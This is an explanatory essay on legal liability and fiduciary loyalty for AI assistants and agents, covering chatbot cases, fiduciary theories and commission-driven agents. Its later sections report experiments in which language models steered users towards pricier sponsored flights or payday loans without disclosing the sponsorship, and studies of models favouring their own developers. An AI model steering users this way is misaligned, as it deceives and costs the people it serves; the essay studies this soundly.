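Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a radiologist carelessly missed the tumour, the patient could hold the trust liable without proving that it had hired or trained him carelessly. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the doctrine requires another legal person who has committed a wrong. The trust could still be vicariously liable for a radiologist who misused the tool, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains.

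A firm that hires an independent contractor is usually liable only if it chose or instructed the contractor carelessly. Here the contractor would be the developer that supplied the tool, so the patient would usually have to sue a company she has no contract with, over software she has never seen.

On these three models, replacing a radiologist with a tool could leave the patient worse off, which is the result that Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. A non-delegable duty mostly avoids this. Despite its name, whoever owes the duty may delegate the work to anybody competent, but remains liable if they do it carelessly. Employers owe their staff such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from another company. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect,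 because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. If it compensates the patient, it may then seek a contribution from the developer, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes.

That example assumes that the developer was at fault. English courts have generally treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that someone takes reasonable care, not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The outcome is less clear if the trust and the developer were both careful but the tool missed the tumour. Mishcon de Reya's summary suggests that the trust would probably be liable even if it had not been negligent in using AI. But a court would have to decide what counts as careless work by a tool that cannot itself be negligent.

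The taskforce concludes that developers or deployers would very probably be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It compares an autonomous system to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with matches is usually still liable even if the child chose to strike one.

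California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused" the harm. The defendant may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame, so the statute does not make it liable for everything the system does.

### Air Canada's chatbot

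When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

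In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are commonly liable for what their staff tell customers.

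Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was buying its service, so it had to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check them against each other. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

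The decision applies the instrument model to ordinary negligence, not to loyalty, since nobody suggested that Air Canada had to put Moffatt's interests before its own. It gives little guidance on how careful a company must be, because the airline provided no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found the airline careless because of a contradiction it could not explain. He did not decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline, which relied on its conditions of carriage but never produced them. National Magazine warned that small-claims courts were unlikely to set the rules on companies' liability for AI.

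Some businesses accept the consequences of their AI system's mistakes without a dispute. Desai and Riedl mention an American chief executive whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

### A Chinese court reaches the opposite result

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against the provider of a general-purpose AI application. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) recounts that a Mr Liang had asked the application about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, it generated replies defending the information, then promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Mr Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

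The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise itself, and that this one had not made one on its provider's behalf. The provider had not used the application to announce terms of compensation, and Mr Liang could not reasonably treat generated text as a commitment by the company. The court then asked whether the provider was at fault for the false information. It declined to apply strict liability, which would make the provider pay for harm from a defective product even if it had been careful, because it thought the burden would hinder innovation.

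The provider had displayed prominent notices that its content might be inaccurate and used the industry's standard methods for improving accuracy. The court found these measures sufficient for a service that answered unpredictable questions on every subject. The court would expect more from services offering healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. For professional questions affecting someone's safety or property, providers must also give a conspicuous warning at an appropriate time.

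The facts explain much of the difference from Air Canada's case. The airline had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own fares, while Mr Liang had asked a general assistant about a university. Moffatt had lost money, and the Chinese court found that Mr Liang had not. According to Freshfields, the taskforce similarly considers a company more likely to be liable for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. Cases remain difficult when an assistant does not speak for a business such as an airline or bank, but gives a user personal advice that she acts on.

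### A pension and a general assistant

Suppose a woman of 61 uses a general-purpose AI assistant most days. One company, the deployer, sells her the service, and another, the developer, built the model. In March she asks what an annuity is, and the assistant correctly explains that it is an income for life bought with a lump sum. In June she tells it that she has two pensions, one worth £25,000 from a job she left in 1989, and asks whether to combine them. The assistant replies that it has considered her situation and that combining them is the best choice for her. She transfers the old pension the next day.

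Her old pension guaranteed that at 65 she could exchange its £25,000 value for £2,500 a year for life, a rate of 10%. If the £25,000 now buys an income at 7%, she will receive £1,750 a year, which is £750 less, and she cannot undo the transfer. A competent pensions adviser would have asked about guarantees before recommending anything.

In ordinary negligence, she would have to show that the deployer owed her a duty of care over the answer in June and that she reasonably relied on it. A notice on the welcome page would help the deployer's defence, but the Hangzhou court's reasoning suggests that the deployer should also have warned her when she asked about her savings. The developer would be harder to sue, since Freshfields reports that makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses they could not foresee. She may also have contributed to her loss, like the driver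 in the taskforce's example who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is dangerous. If the transfer form stated plainly that she was giving up a guarantee and she signed it anyway, a court could reduce her damages.

None of this would give her a right to loyalty. If the deployer had received a commission on the transfer, she would need another basis for objecting to it.

### Information fiduciaries

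The best-known proposal for such a duty predates modern AI assistants. In the mid-2010s Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that collect large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". Just as a financial adviser may not exploit what he knows about a client, a platform could not use what it knows about its users against them. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea back to Ian Kerr, who argued in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship.

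On this account, the company owes the woman a duty as soon as it starts collecting information about her, in March at the latest. It could not sell her details in June to a firm that persuades people to move their pensions. It is less clear that the duty would cover a bad answer from the company's own assistant, because the proposal was mainly about what companies do with data.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company earns money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors can't put users first without damaging the business they must run for shareholders.

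A company with shareholders can still be loyal to its customers. Schwab has shareholders, and its advisory subsidiaries owed their clients a fiduciary duty. Directors are supposed to pursue profit within the law, and a duty to users would be part of the law. An adviser who charges a fee can serve clients loyally and still make money, but Khan and Pozen's objection is much stronger against a company whose main source of income is conduct that loyalty would forbid. An assistant funded by subscriptions is closer to the adviser, and one funded by advertising or commissions is closer to the platforms they criticised.

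Balkin's proposal led to bills in several American legislatures but never became general law. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues attribute that failure partly to the fact that platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely receive a task from any of them.

### When an assistant presents itself as an adviser

Marks similarly argues that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation by the person served, and a vulnerability that comes from trusting someone. A social network has none of these. Its users scroll, post and look at photographs, but they do not ask it to take charge of anything. By contrast, companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and people hand them particular problems and trust the answers.

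He would not treat every such system as a fiduciary's instrument. A "doctor bot" is not a doctor, and a user may reasonably expect less of it. A court would have to look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users relied on it. The possible cases range from products sold to fill a role that fiduciaries have traditionally filled to systems that never claimed authority but whose users attributed it to them.

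In March the woman asked for a definition and received one, which would probably create no fiduciary duty. In June the assistant told her that it had considered her situation and knew what was best for her. Under Marks's approach, a duty could begin with that statement, because it presented the assistant as her adviser and she relied on it. If the deployer had advertised the product as a personal pensions coach, the duty could have begun when she first asked it about pensions.

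The deployer would owe the duty because it put the system in front of her. Marks's duty has three parts. Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting a user's emotional reliance, so the deployer could not take a hidden commission on the transfer. Confidentiality would stop the deployer from selling what she had revealed. Care would require competence suited to the system's purpose and capabilities. That is a lower standard than a pensions specialist would have to meet, but the assistant probably still fell short of it, because it could explain guaranteed annuities and so could have asked whether she had one.

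The duty would cover only what the system undertook. Advising the woman on her pension would not make the deployer her solicitor or give it fiduciary duties to all its other customers.

Marks thinks courts can do all this without new legislation, since they have always decided from the facts whether an unfamiliar relationship is fiduciary. English courts would probably accept only part of his test. In *Hopcraft*, the car finance case, the Supreme Court held that trust and dependence do not create a fiduciary duty without an undertaking to act for the other person. Marketing and self-presentation could be evidence of an undertaking, which is judged objectively, but how users rely on a system would carry less weight.

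He also argues that a company should not be able to disclaim the duty in its standard terms. Otherwise the deployer could design the assistant to win the woman's trust, then point to a clause she never read stating that nothing it tells her is advice. A specific warning in the conversation is different. If the assistant had told her it could not see whether her old pension had a guarantee, and that she should ask the provider before moving it, that would have been good advice, and she would have had no reason to rely on the assistant for that point.

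The difficulty with Marks's account is that a deployer may not know when it has taken on a duty. A language model's wording varies, so the assistant might tell one user that combining pensions is often convenient and tell the next that it is best for her. It might do this even if the deployer has instructed the model never to present itself as an adviser. Marks accepts this consequence, and thinks the new element in these cases is that a system can create a duty through its own output. Agency law offers a rough precedent, since a company can be bound by a salesman who promises more than his manager allowed if customers had good reason to think he had authority.

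### When the duty grows out of months of use

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that every exchange between a user and an assistant also involves the company that controls the assistant. His account has three conditions. The company has discretion over matters central to the user's welfare, such as how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The user is vulnerable to those choices because she cannot inspect or change them. She also comes to rely on the company as she invests more information and effort in the assistant.

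Lange accepts that these conditions alone do not make anyone a fiduciary, since an employer also has discretion over matters important to its staff. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user. He thinks it can do so by building an assistant that expresses concern for her interests and invites her to depend on it. The undertaking is stronger if the product is meant for advice or companionship, if it encourages personal disclosures, and if it is designed for long-term use. A general assistant that someone has used for months, customised and entrusted with personal information meets all three tests.

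On this view, the deployer may have owed the woman fiduciary duties before she mentioned her pensions, though nobody could say exactly when they began. If she had been using the assistant since January and had told it about her health, family and money, the duties might have begun some time in the spring. They might not have begun at all if she had first used it in June, even though the bad advice would have been the same.

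Once they begin, there are four of them:

| Duty | What it requires, according to Lange | In the pension case |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The company may not put its commercial interests before the user's | It may not steer her towards a transfer because it earns a commission |
| Care | The company must use informed judgement, and must find out what it needs to know | It must look for signs that users are losing guarantees |
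| Candour | The company must disclose important facts at the start and important changes later | If an update stops the assistant asking about guarantees, it must tell her |
| Good faith | The company may revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship | It may not override the settings she chose because it thinks it knows what is good for her |

Lange's duty of care differs most from the usual one in requiring the company to look for patterns of harm across users. A user reading her own conversations may not notice a harm that builds up over months, but the company can find it by examining many users' conversations together. A company that could have found such a pattern and did not look has breached the duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. In the pension case, a single bad answer might not be a breach, but the breach would be much clearer if 200 users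 had lost guarantees in the same way since the winter and nobody had checked.

His evidence for candour comes mainly from companion apps. After one company changed its AI companion's behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold. This shows that an undisclosed change can matter a great deal to people, though someone who uses an assistant for pensions and recipes may not be attached to it in the same way.

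Lange writes about how companies should organise themselves and does not set out a claim the woman could bring in court. He recommends independent reviews, records of decisions and advance notice of changes, which could protect future users but would not restore her £750 a year. Marks's account is more useful to someone who has already suffered a loss, though Lange's might prevent more losses.

Benthall and Shekman define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds duties its operator already owes, and they take no position on which systems should be subject to such duties. Their definition therefore gives the woman no claim against the deployer of a general assistant unless some other rule makes the deployer a fiduciary. The position would change if the trustees of her old pension had put the same model on their website, because they already owed her care and loyalty. Benthall and Shekman also collect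 specific duties from earlier proposals for AI assistants, including a duty to make adequate requests for the user's input, which here means asking about the guarantee.

### How far should the duties spread?

A duty that arises from a helpful manner and regular use could cover almost everyone who uses an assistant. Lange's account is especially open to this objection because he thinks ordinary long-term use of a general assistant is enough to trigger all four duties. Someone who has used a customised assistant for a year to plan meals and write emails would be owed loyalty, care, candour and good faith. The company would also have to examine her conversations for patterns of harm, which Lange acknowledges gives it more power over her. Marks's version is narrower because it covers only what the system undertook to do.

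Wide duties can also conflict. Suppose a husband and wife are divorcing and each asks the same assistant how to get the larger share of his pension. A solicitor could not act for both of them, but the deployer of a popular assistant routinely does, probably without knowing it. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality, under which trustees may balance beneficiaries' interests as long as they do not favour themselves. That works for members of one pension scheme, who share a fund and a set of rules, but is little help to two people who each want an adviser on their side. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

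Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, defends a broad duty for conversational systems designed to seem human. He answers the objection that a tool cannot be a fiduciary by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. He also argues that a loyal assistant need not be overbearing, since it could warn a user about vaping and still answer her question about it. He admits that deciding which harms an assistant should prevent would need careful judgement in each context. A financial adviser has the same problem when a client insists on a risky investment, but he deals with one client at a time and can ask what she understands.

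### Which company, if several control the system?

Cheong and colleagues doubt that the law of agency applies simply to these systems, because it assumes one agent who serves one principal. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the company that built the product around it and the user who instructs it. In their view, none of these companies fits the legal role of agent on its own.

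Lange assigns duties according to who has control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. This is fair in principle, but the woman would have trouble using it. She cannot tell whether the assistant failed to ask about guarantees because of how the developer trained the model or because the deployer had told it to keep its answers short. Marks's rule is easier for her to use, since she knows who sold her the service.

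Holding the deployer liable can be hard on it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes such deployers as the "squeezed middle", liable to customers but unable to pass the cost back to the model's developer. If 50 users each recover £10,000, the deployer owes £500,000. If its contract caps its recovery from the developer at £60,000, it bears the other £440,000. That seems reasonable if the deployer chose to offer pension advice without testing the system, but it is much harsher if the fault was in a model the deployer had no means of inspecting. The hospital trust's position suggests a compromise, in which the user recovers everything from the deployer and the law then divides the cost between deployer and developer according to fault. But a developer with enough bargaining power may be able to contract out of its share.

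### Would providers withdraw useful help?

A provider could avoid these risks by refusing to discuss pensions. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask an assistant about combining their pensions. Its answers save 900 of them £100 each in charges but lose 10 others £5,000 each, so users are £40,000 better off overall. If the provider had to pay for every loss but received nothing for the savings, it would owe £50,000 a month. It would probably stop answering, and the 900 would miss out on £90,000 in savings.

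In reply to objections about feasibility, Erickson argues that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint, yet they operate under these duties. The comparison is weaker for a free assistant. A solicitor can turn clients away, and her fees help pay for her insurance. A free assistant has no fees to pay claims from, and many of its users could not afford a solicitor.

A duty of care covers only losses caused by carelessness, though. If a question about guarantees would prevent nine of the ten losses, a provider that adds the question would face at most one claim and have a good defence to it. The risk that providers will refuse to answer is greatest when they can't tell in advance what a court will consider careful, because refusing is then the cheapest precaution. A duty of loyalty gives them less reason to refuse, since a provider can comply by giving up a hidden commission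 while still answering the question. But if commissions were paying for a free service, the provider might have to start charging for it.

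## What does loyalty require of an AI agent whose provider has interests of its own?

If an AI agent's provider (the developer, the deployer or both) owes the user loyalty, the provider's own gains must not influence what the agent chooses for her unless she has given informed consent. The provider can breach this duty without anyone lying to her.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. But the user has the item at a price she said she would accept, and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

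Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai point out that this agent was helpful and did no apparent harm, so loyalty has to be a further requirement. Loyalty entitles the user to the whole benefit of the agent's work.

### How a provider's interest reaches the agent

Hidden instructions are the most direct way for a provider's interests to influence an agent. A deployer usually places instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types, and the model generally gives them priority. Riedl and Desai cite an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. That is reasonable for an assistant on a shop's website, since customers expect a shop to promote its own goods, but it would be disloyal in an agent that a user had asked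 to compare products from different sellers.

A provider can also restrict the list of products. If the $425 seller is not on the list, the agent will choose the $450 offer as the cheapest it can find, and its reasoning will not look biased.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a subtler method, which works through the questions the agent asks. In its scenario, a platform gains from the sale of one product and has its assistant ask about the feature on which that product excels. For example, an agent might ask a traveller how much she cares about a suitcase's weight, because the sponsored suitcase is the lightest, but never ask about durability, which matters more to her. She answers truthfully and the software ranks the suitcases faithfully by her answers, so an auditor who checked only the ranking would find no fault.

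Training can have a similar effect without any instruction. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays extra for a record player because the seller promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the agent. The user pays more because of a priority she did not choose, even though nobody earns a commission.

Some providers also profit from keeping people inside their product. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), discusses an Amazon agent that buys goods from competing websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. This is convenient for the shopper and gives Amazon data on purchases from its competitors. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. A provider with an incentive to keep users in its product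 might design an agent to ask five questions when two would do, or to suggest another task whenever the user finishes one.

### A $40 commission

Suppose a shopping agent gives each offer a score and buys the one with the highest:

score = −price + *w* × commission

The commission is what the seller pays the provider, and *w* is the weight the provider gives to its own income. Two sellers offer the same product. One charges $310 and pays no commission, while the other charges $330 and pays a $40 commission.

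| *w* | Score of the $310 offer | Score of the $330 offer | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −310 | −330 | The $310 offer |
| 0.5 | −310 | −310 | Either (a tie) |
| 0.75 | −310 | −300 | The $330 offer |
| 1 | −310 | −290 | The $330 offer |

The more expensive offer wins once *w* exceeds the extra price divided by the extra commission, which is 0.5. The user sees only the recommendation, not the scores, the commission or the losing offer.

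The user did not ask the agent to maximise her joint income with the provider, which is what a weight of 1 does. A provider could defend that weight as even-handed, since it counts a dollar for the provider the same as a dollar for her. She pays $20 more and the provider receives $40, so together they are $20 better off. But if the provider told her about the commission and passed on $30 of it, both would do better than with the $310 offer, because she would pay $300 after the rebate and the provider would keep $10. A provider that can keep the commission secret has little reason to propose this.

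Across a million such purchases, users would pay $20 million more and the provider would collect $40 million, but no single user would lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

Setting *w* to zero would stop the commission from affecting the score, but the agent would still not be loyal if the provider had already removed the $310 seller from the list. Schwab's robo-adviser clients had a similar problem because the firm fixed the cash allocation before its software chose anything for them.

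### What assistants do when told to favour a sponsor

Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. A clearly labelled advertisement next to an answer need not affect the answer. Several experiments have examined what happens when the sponsor's interest influences the recommendation.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as booking assistants for a travel company. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

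Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A human agent could not justify a secret commission by saying that the client could afford it, even though an extra $600 hurts a rich traveller less than a poor one.

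In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the first test on twelve models. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. That figure depends on which judge classified the replies. The researchers used a language model, and two other judges put the rate for the same replies at 65% and 71%.

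They also varied the commission, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising it from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model was therefore not calculating anything like the score in the commission example. Wu and colleagues also found that models responded inconsistently to the size of the commission. An engineer can find *w* in an ordinary ranking program and set it to zero, but a language model asked to favour a sponsor may have no such number to change.

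### Does it help to tell the model to put the user first?

Maier and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o. Some were company instructions in the system prompt, and others were sentences a user could add to her request.

| Who gives the instruction | What it asks for | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No added instruction | 45% |
| Company | Serve only the customer | 26% |
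| Company | Weigh the customer and the company equally | 35% |
| Company | Serve only the company | 47% |
| User | Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3% |
| User | Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 13% |
| User | Act as my independent travel adviser | 6% |
| User | List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 0% |

Even when the company told the agent to serve only the customer, it still recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to about one customer in four. Among the models that Wu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended that flight more often after this instruction, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often whichever side the researchers told it to serve. A provider therefore cannot assume that a sentence in the system prompt will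 make its agent loyal to the customer.

The user's request for a table worked best, cutting the average across the ten open-weight models from 47% to 1%. But that request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the table alone may not account for the whole drop. A table also suits flights better than pensions, where a user may not know which columns it needs. And a user who has to know about the problem and guard against it herself is not getting what loyalty is supposed to provide.

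Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these two experiments, so the percentages do not describe today's assistants. But the results show that a mild commercial instruction was enough to make many capable models act against the user's interest.

### Bias towards the developer without any instruction

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for bias when nobody had told the model to favour anyone. In one test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer from another company. He asked for short summaries of research papers on how much interesting work matters. The researchers varied the two companies, which should have made no difference to the model's answer.

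Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 often cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful by reshaping them, which gives users a reason not to worry if a job offer looks dull. It cited the paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving the current job more strongly when the offer was Anthropic's. A user who checked the citations would have found a real paper, but could not have known that the choice of papers depended on the employer.

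All the Claude models in this test favoured Anthropic, while OpenAI's models showed no bias and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers had developed their tasks mainly by testing Claude, so the results are not a ranking of the companies. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models to rank AI systems for various uses and found the strongest self-promotion in OpenAI's models. Across the three companies they studied, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark performance would justify.

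Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own developer than on others, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. The largest effect, xAI's, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour for its own company and complete disfavour for the rest. These results concern the tone of a discussion, not advice on what to buy. Still, Anthropic's models showed the bias even though Anthropic says in its published constitution for them that it does not want Claude to privilege its interests when helping users, so stating the aim has not been enough to achieve it.

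The source of this bias is uncertain. A developer may have trained it in, deliberately or by accident. The identity a model is given also seems to affect the bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and a Gemini model which system they were, sometimes falsely. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to job candidates or software associated with the identity they had been given.

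The models did not reliably disclose their own possible conflicts of interest. Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in about 55% of its answers when the job offer came from Anthropic, and in 6% when the user already worked there. Most other models mentioned any bias less than 1% of the time.

Withholding information worked better. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents to pick the best of several answers, which all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it from both. A provider could likewise keep commission data away from the part of its system that makes recommendations. Hiding the seller's name would be harder, because users normally want to know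 it.

### Can an agent with no self-interest be disloyal?

American agency law forbids an agent to take secret profits, help the other side, compete with the person it serves, or use her confidential information for itself. These strict rules guard against human temptation, which a program might not feel, and some legal scholars have doubted that a program needs them. Kolt quotes one who wrote that people trust computers more than humans because computers "do not embezzle".

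Kolt accepts that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, though growing. But he argues that agents can still fail to serve the user's interests, for example by misleading her or using her private information to produce personalised marketing. For-profit companies build the most advanced agents, so an agent may serve its provider's interests even if it doesn't pursue its own.

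The commission example supports Kolt. The software keeps none of the $40, and it would choose the $330 offer just as reliably if it had no interests at all. The objection might show that the program is not a disloyal fiduciary, which depends partly on whether loyalty needs a motive. But it does not show that the user received loyal service, and it does not excuse the provider that set *w*.

A duty of loyalty is harder to apply when a model is biased towards its developer. Suppose an independent careers service builds its product on a model that favours jobs at the model's developer. The service earns nothing from the bias and may not know about it. It has not put its own interests first, so its failure looks more like carelessness in choosing and testing the model than disloyalty. The developer gains, but it may have no relationship with the user that could create a duty of loyalty. A rule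 that applied only to the company the user deals with could fail to cover this case.

Kolt thinks an overarching duty of loyalty is needed because users may not know about a conflict, and because their instructions will always leave gaps. He discusses several possible rules, including a presumption of disloyalty, under which the provider would have to explain how the agent's actions served the user. This would help the buyer of the $330 product, because only the provider has the records. Applying the presumption to every purchase would be expensive, but a regulator could limit it to cases where the agent chose an option that paid the provider more.

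### Disclosure, prohibition or a full duty

The lightest rule would require the provider to disclose its interest and obtain the user's consent. As with robo-advice, a vague notice at sign-up would do little to help her. She would benefit much more from learning, just before the purchase, that the same product costs $310 elsewhere and that the provider earns $40 if she pays $330. Few people would then consent, so such a specific disclosure would have much the same effect as a ban.

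Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure has value but does not solve the problem. It works only if the user has the time and skill to judge what she reads, and an alternative if she dislikes it. With an agent, she may not see the options it rejected, or may have authorised it to act without asking her. An agent that paused to explain every commission would be much less useful.

A second kind of rule bans particular conflicts of interest. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other companies. A ban on commissions that differ between competing products would deal with the $40 directly. Such rules are fairly easy to understand and enforce, but a provider can comply with them and still steer users in ways the rules don't cover, such as by choosing which questions to ask.

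A full duty of loyalty covers disloyal methods that nobody has listed, but a provider would have to predict what a court would consider disloyal. The Stanford brief proposes such a duty for developers and deployers and spells out four obligations to make it more definite. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and ensure that it does not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

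The word "materially" could let a provider argue that $20 on a $310 purchase is too little to count, although it would add up to $20 million over a million purchases. The traditional rule on secret profits is stricter and would make a fiduciary hand over the $40 regardless of the client's loss. The brief also proposes starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the law might not cover an ordinary shopping agent at first.

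Genasci Smith and colleagues call for action at three levels:

- **Technical standards bodies** would develop digital credentials for agents. A bank or shop could then check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised.
- **Federal regulators**, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would keep a registry of agents and receive reports of harmful incidents. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, though it has not yet shown how it will apply that power to agents that favour their providers.
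- **Congress** would create the fiduciary duty by statute, limited to what the user has delegated. It would also pass a federal privacy law and make incident reports compulsory.

Only the statute would directly address the commission. A shop can learn from a credential whom an agent represents, but not whether the agent is choosing in that person's interest. Credentials and incident reports would still help investigators find the responsible company, which matters because people who receive a disloyal recommendation usually can't tell that it is disloyal.

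Marks thinks courts can recognise a duty without new legislation, but the brief describes that as unlikely. American agency law requires the person served to control the agent, and users do not control developers or deployers. Senator Mark Warner proposed a draft bill in June 2026 that would set up an FTC registry and prohibit agents from benefiting their own side to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August.

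### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors. The rule would have required firms to look for conflicts of interest in that technology. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. An adviser whose software used the scoring formula would have had to remove the commission from the score or otherwise stop it from affecting clients.

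Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and much of the financial industry opposed it. Critics objected that it defined the technology so broadly that it could include a simple spreadsheet. They also argued that existing duties already covered these conflicts, that investors should be free to accept a conflict they know about, and that firms would abandon useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with more than a dozen others.

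The objection about spreadsheets has some merit, because a rule that covers every calculation is expensive to follow. But the scoring formula fits easily into a spreadsheet and would cost a client the same $20 there as in the most advanced AI system, which is a reason to define such a rule by the conflict instead of the technology. The withdrawal did not change advisers' existing fiduciary duty, which full disclosure and informed consent can still satisfy.

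### When the user's wishes are not a sufficient guide

Suppose a man asks an agent to arrange a $500 payday loan. The lender charges $75 for two weeks. If he renews the loan four times, he will have paid $375 and will still owe the $500.

An agent plainly breaches its duty of loyalty if the idea it suggests comes from a sponsor. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe serious money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A user with such problems can't easily shop around, so the request for a comparison table would probably not protect him.

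What loyalty requires is harder to say when the man asks for the loan himself. If the agent simply refused, he might find a worse lender on his own. A loyal agent would tell him what the loan is likely to cost, look for something cheaper and ask him to confirm before it signed anything. If he still wanted the loan, arranging it would not be disloyal, as long as he knew about any fee the provider earned from the lender.

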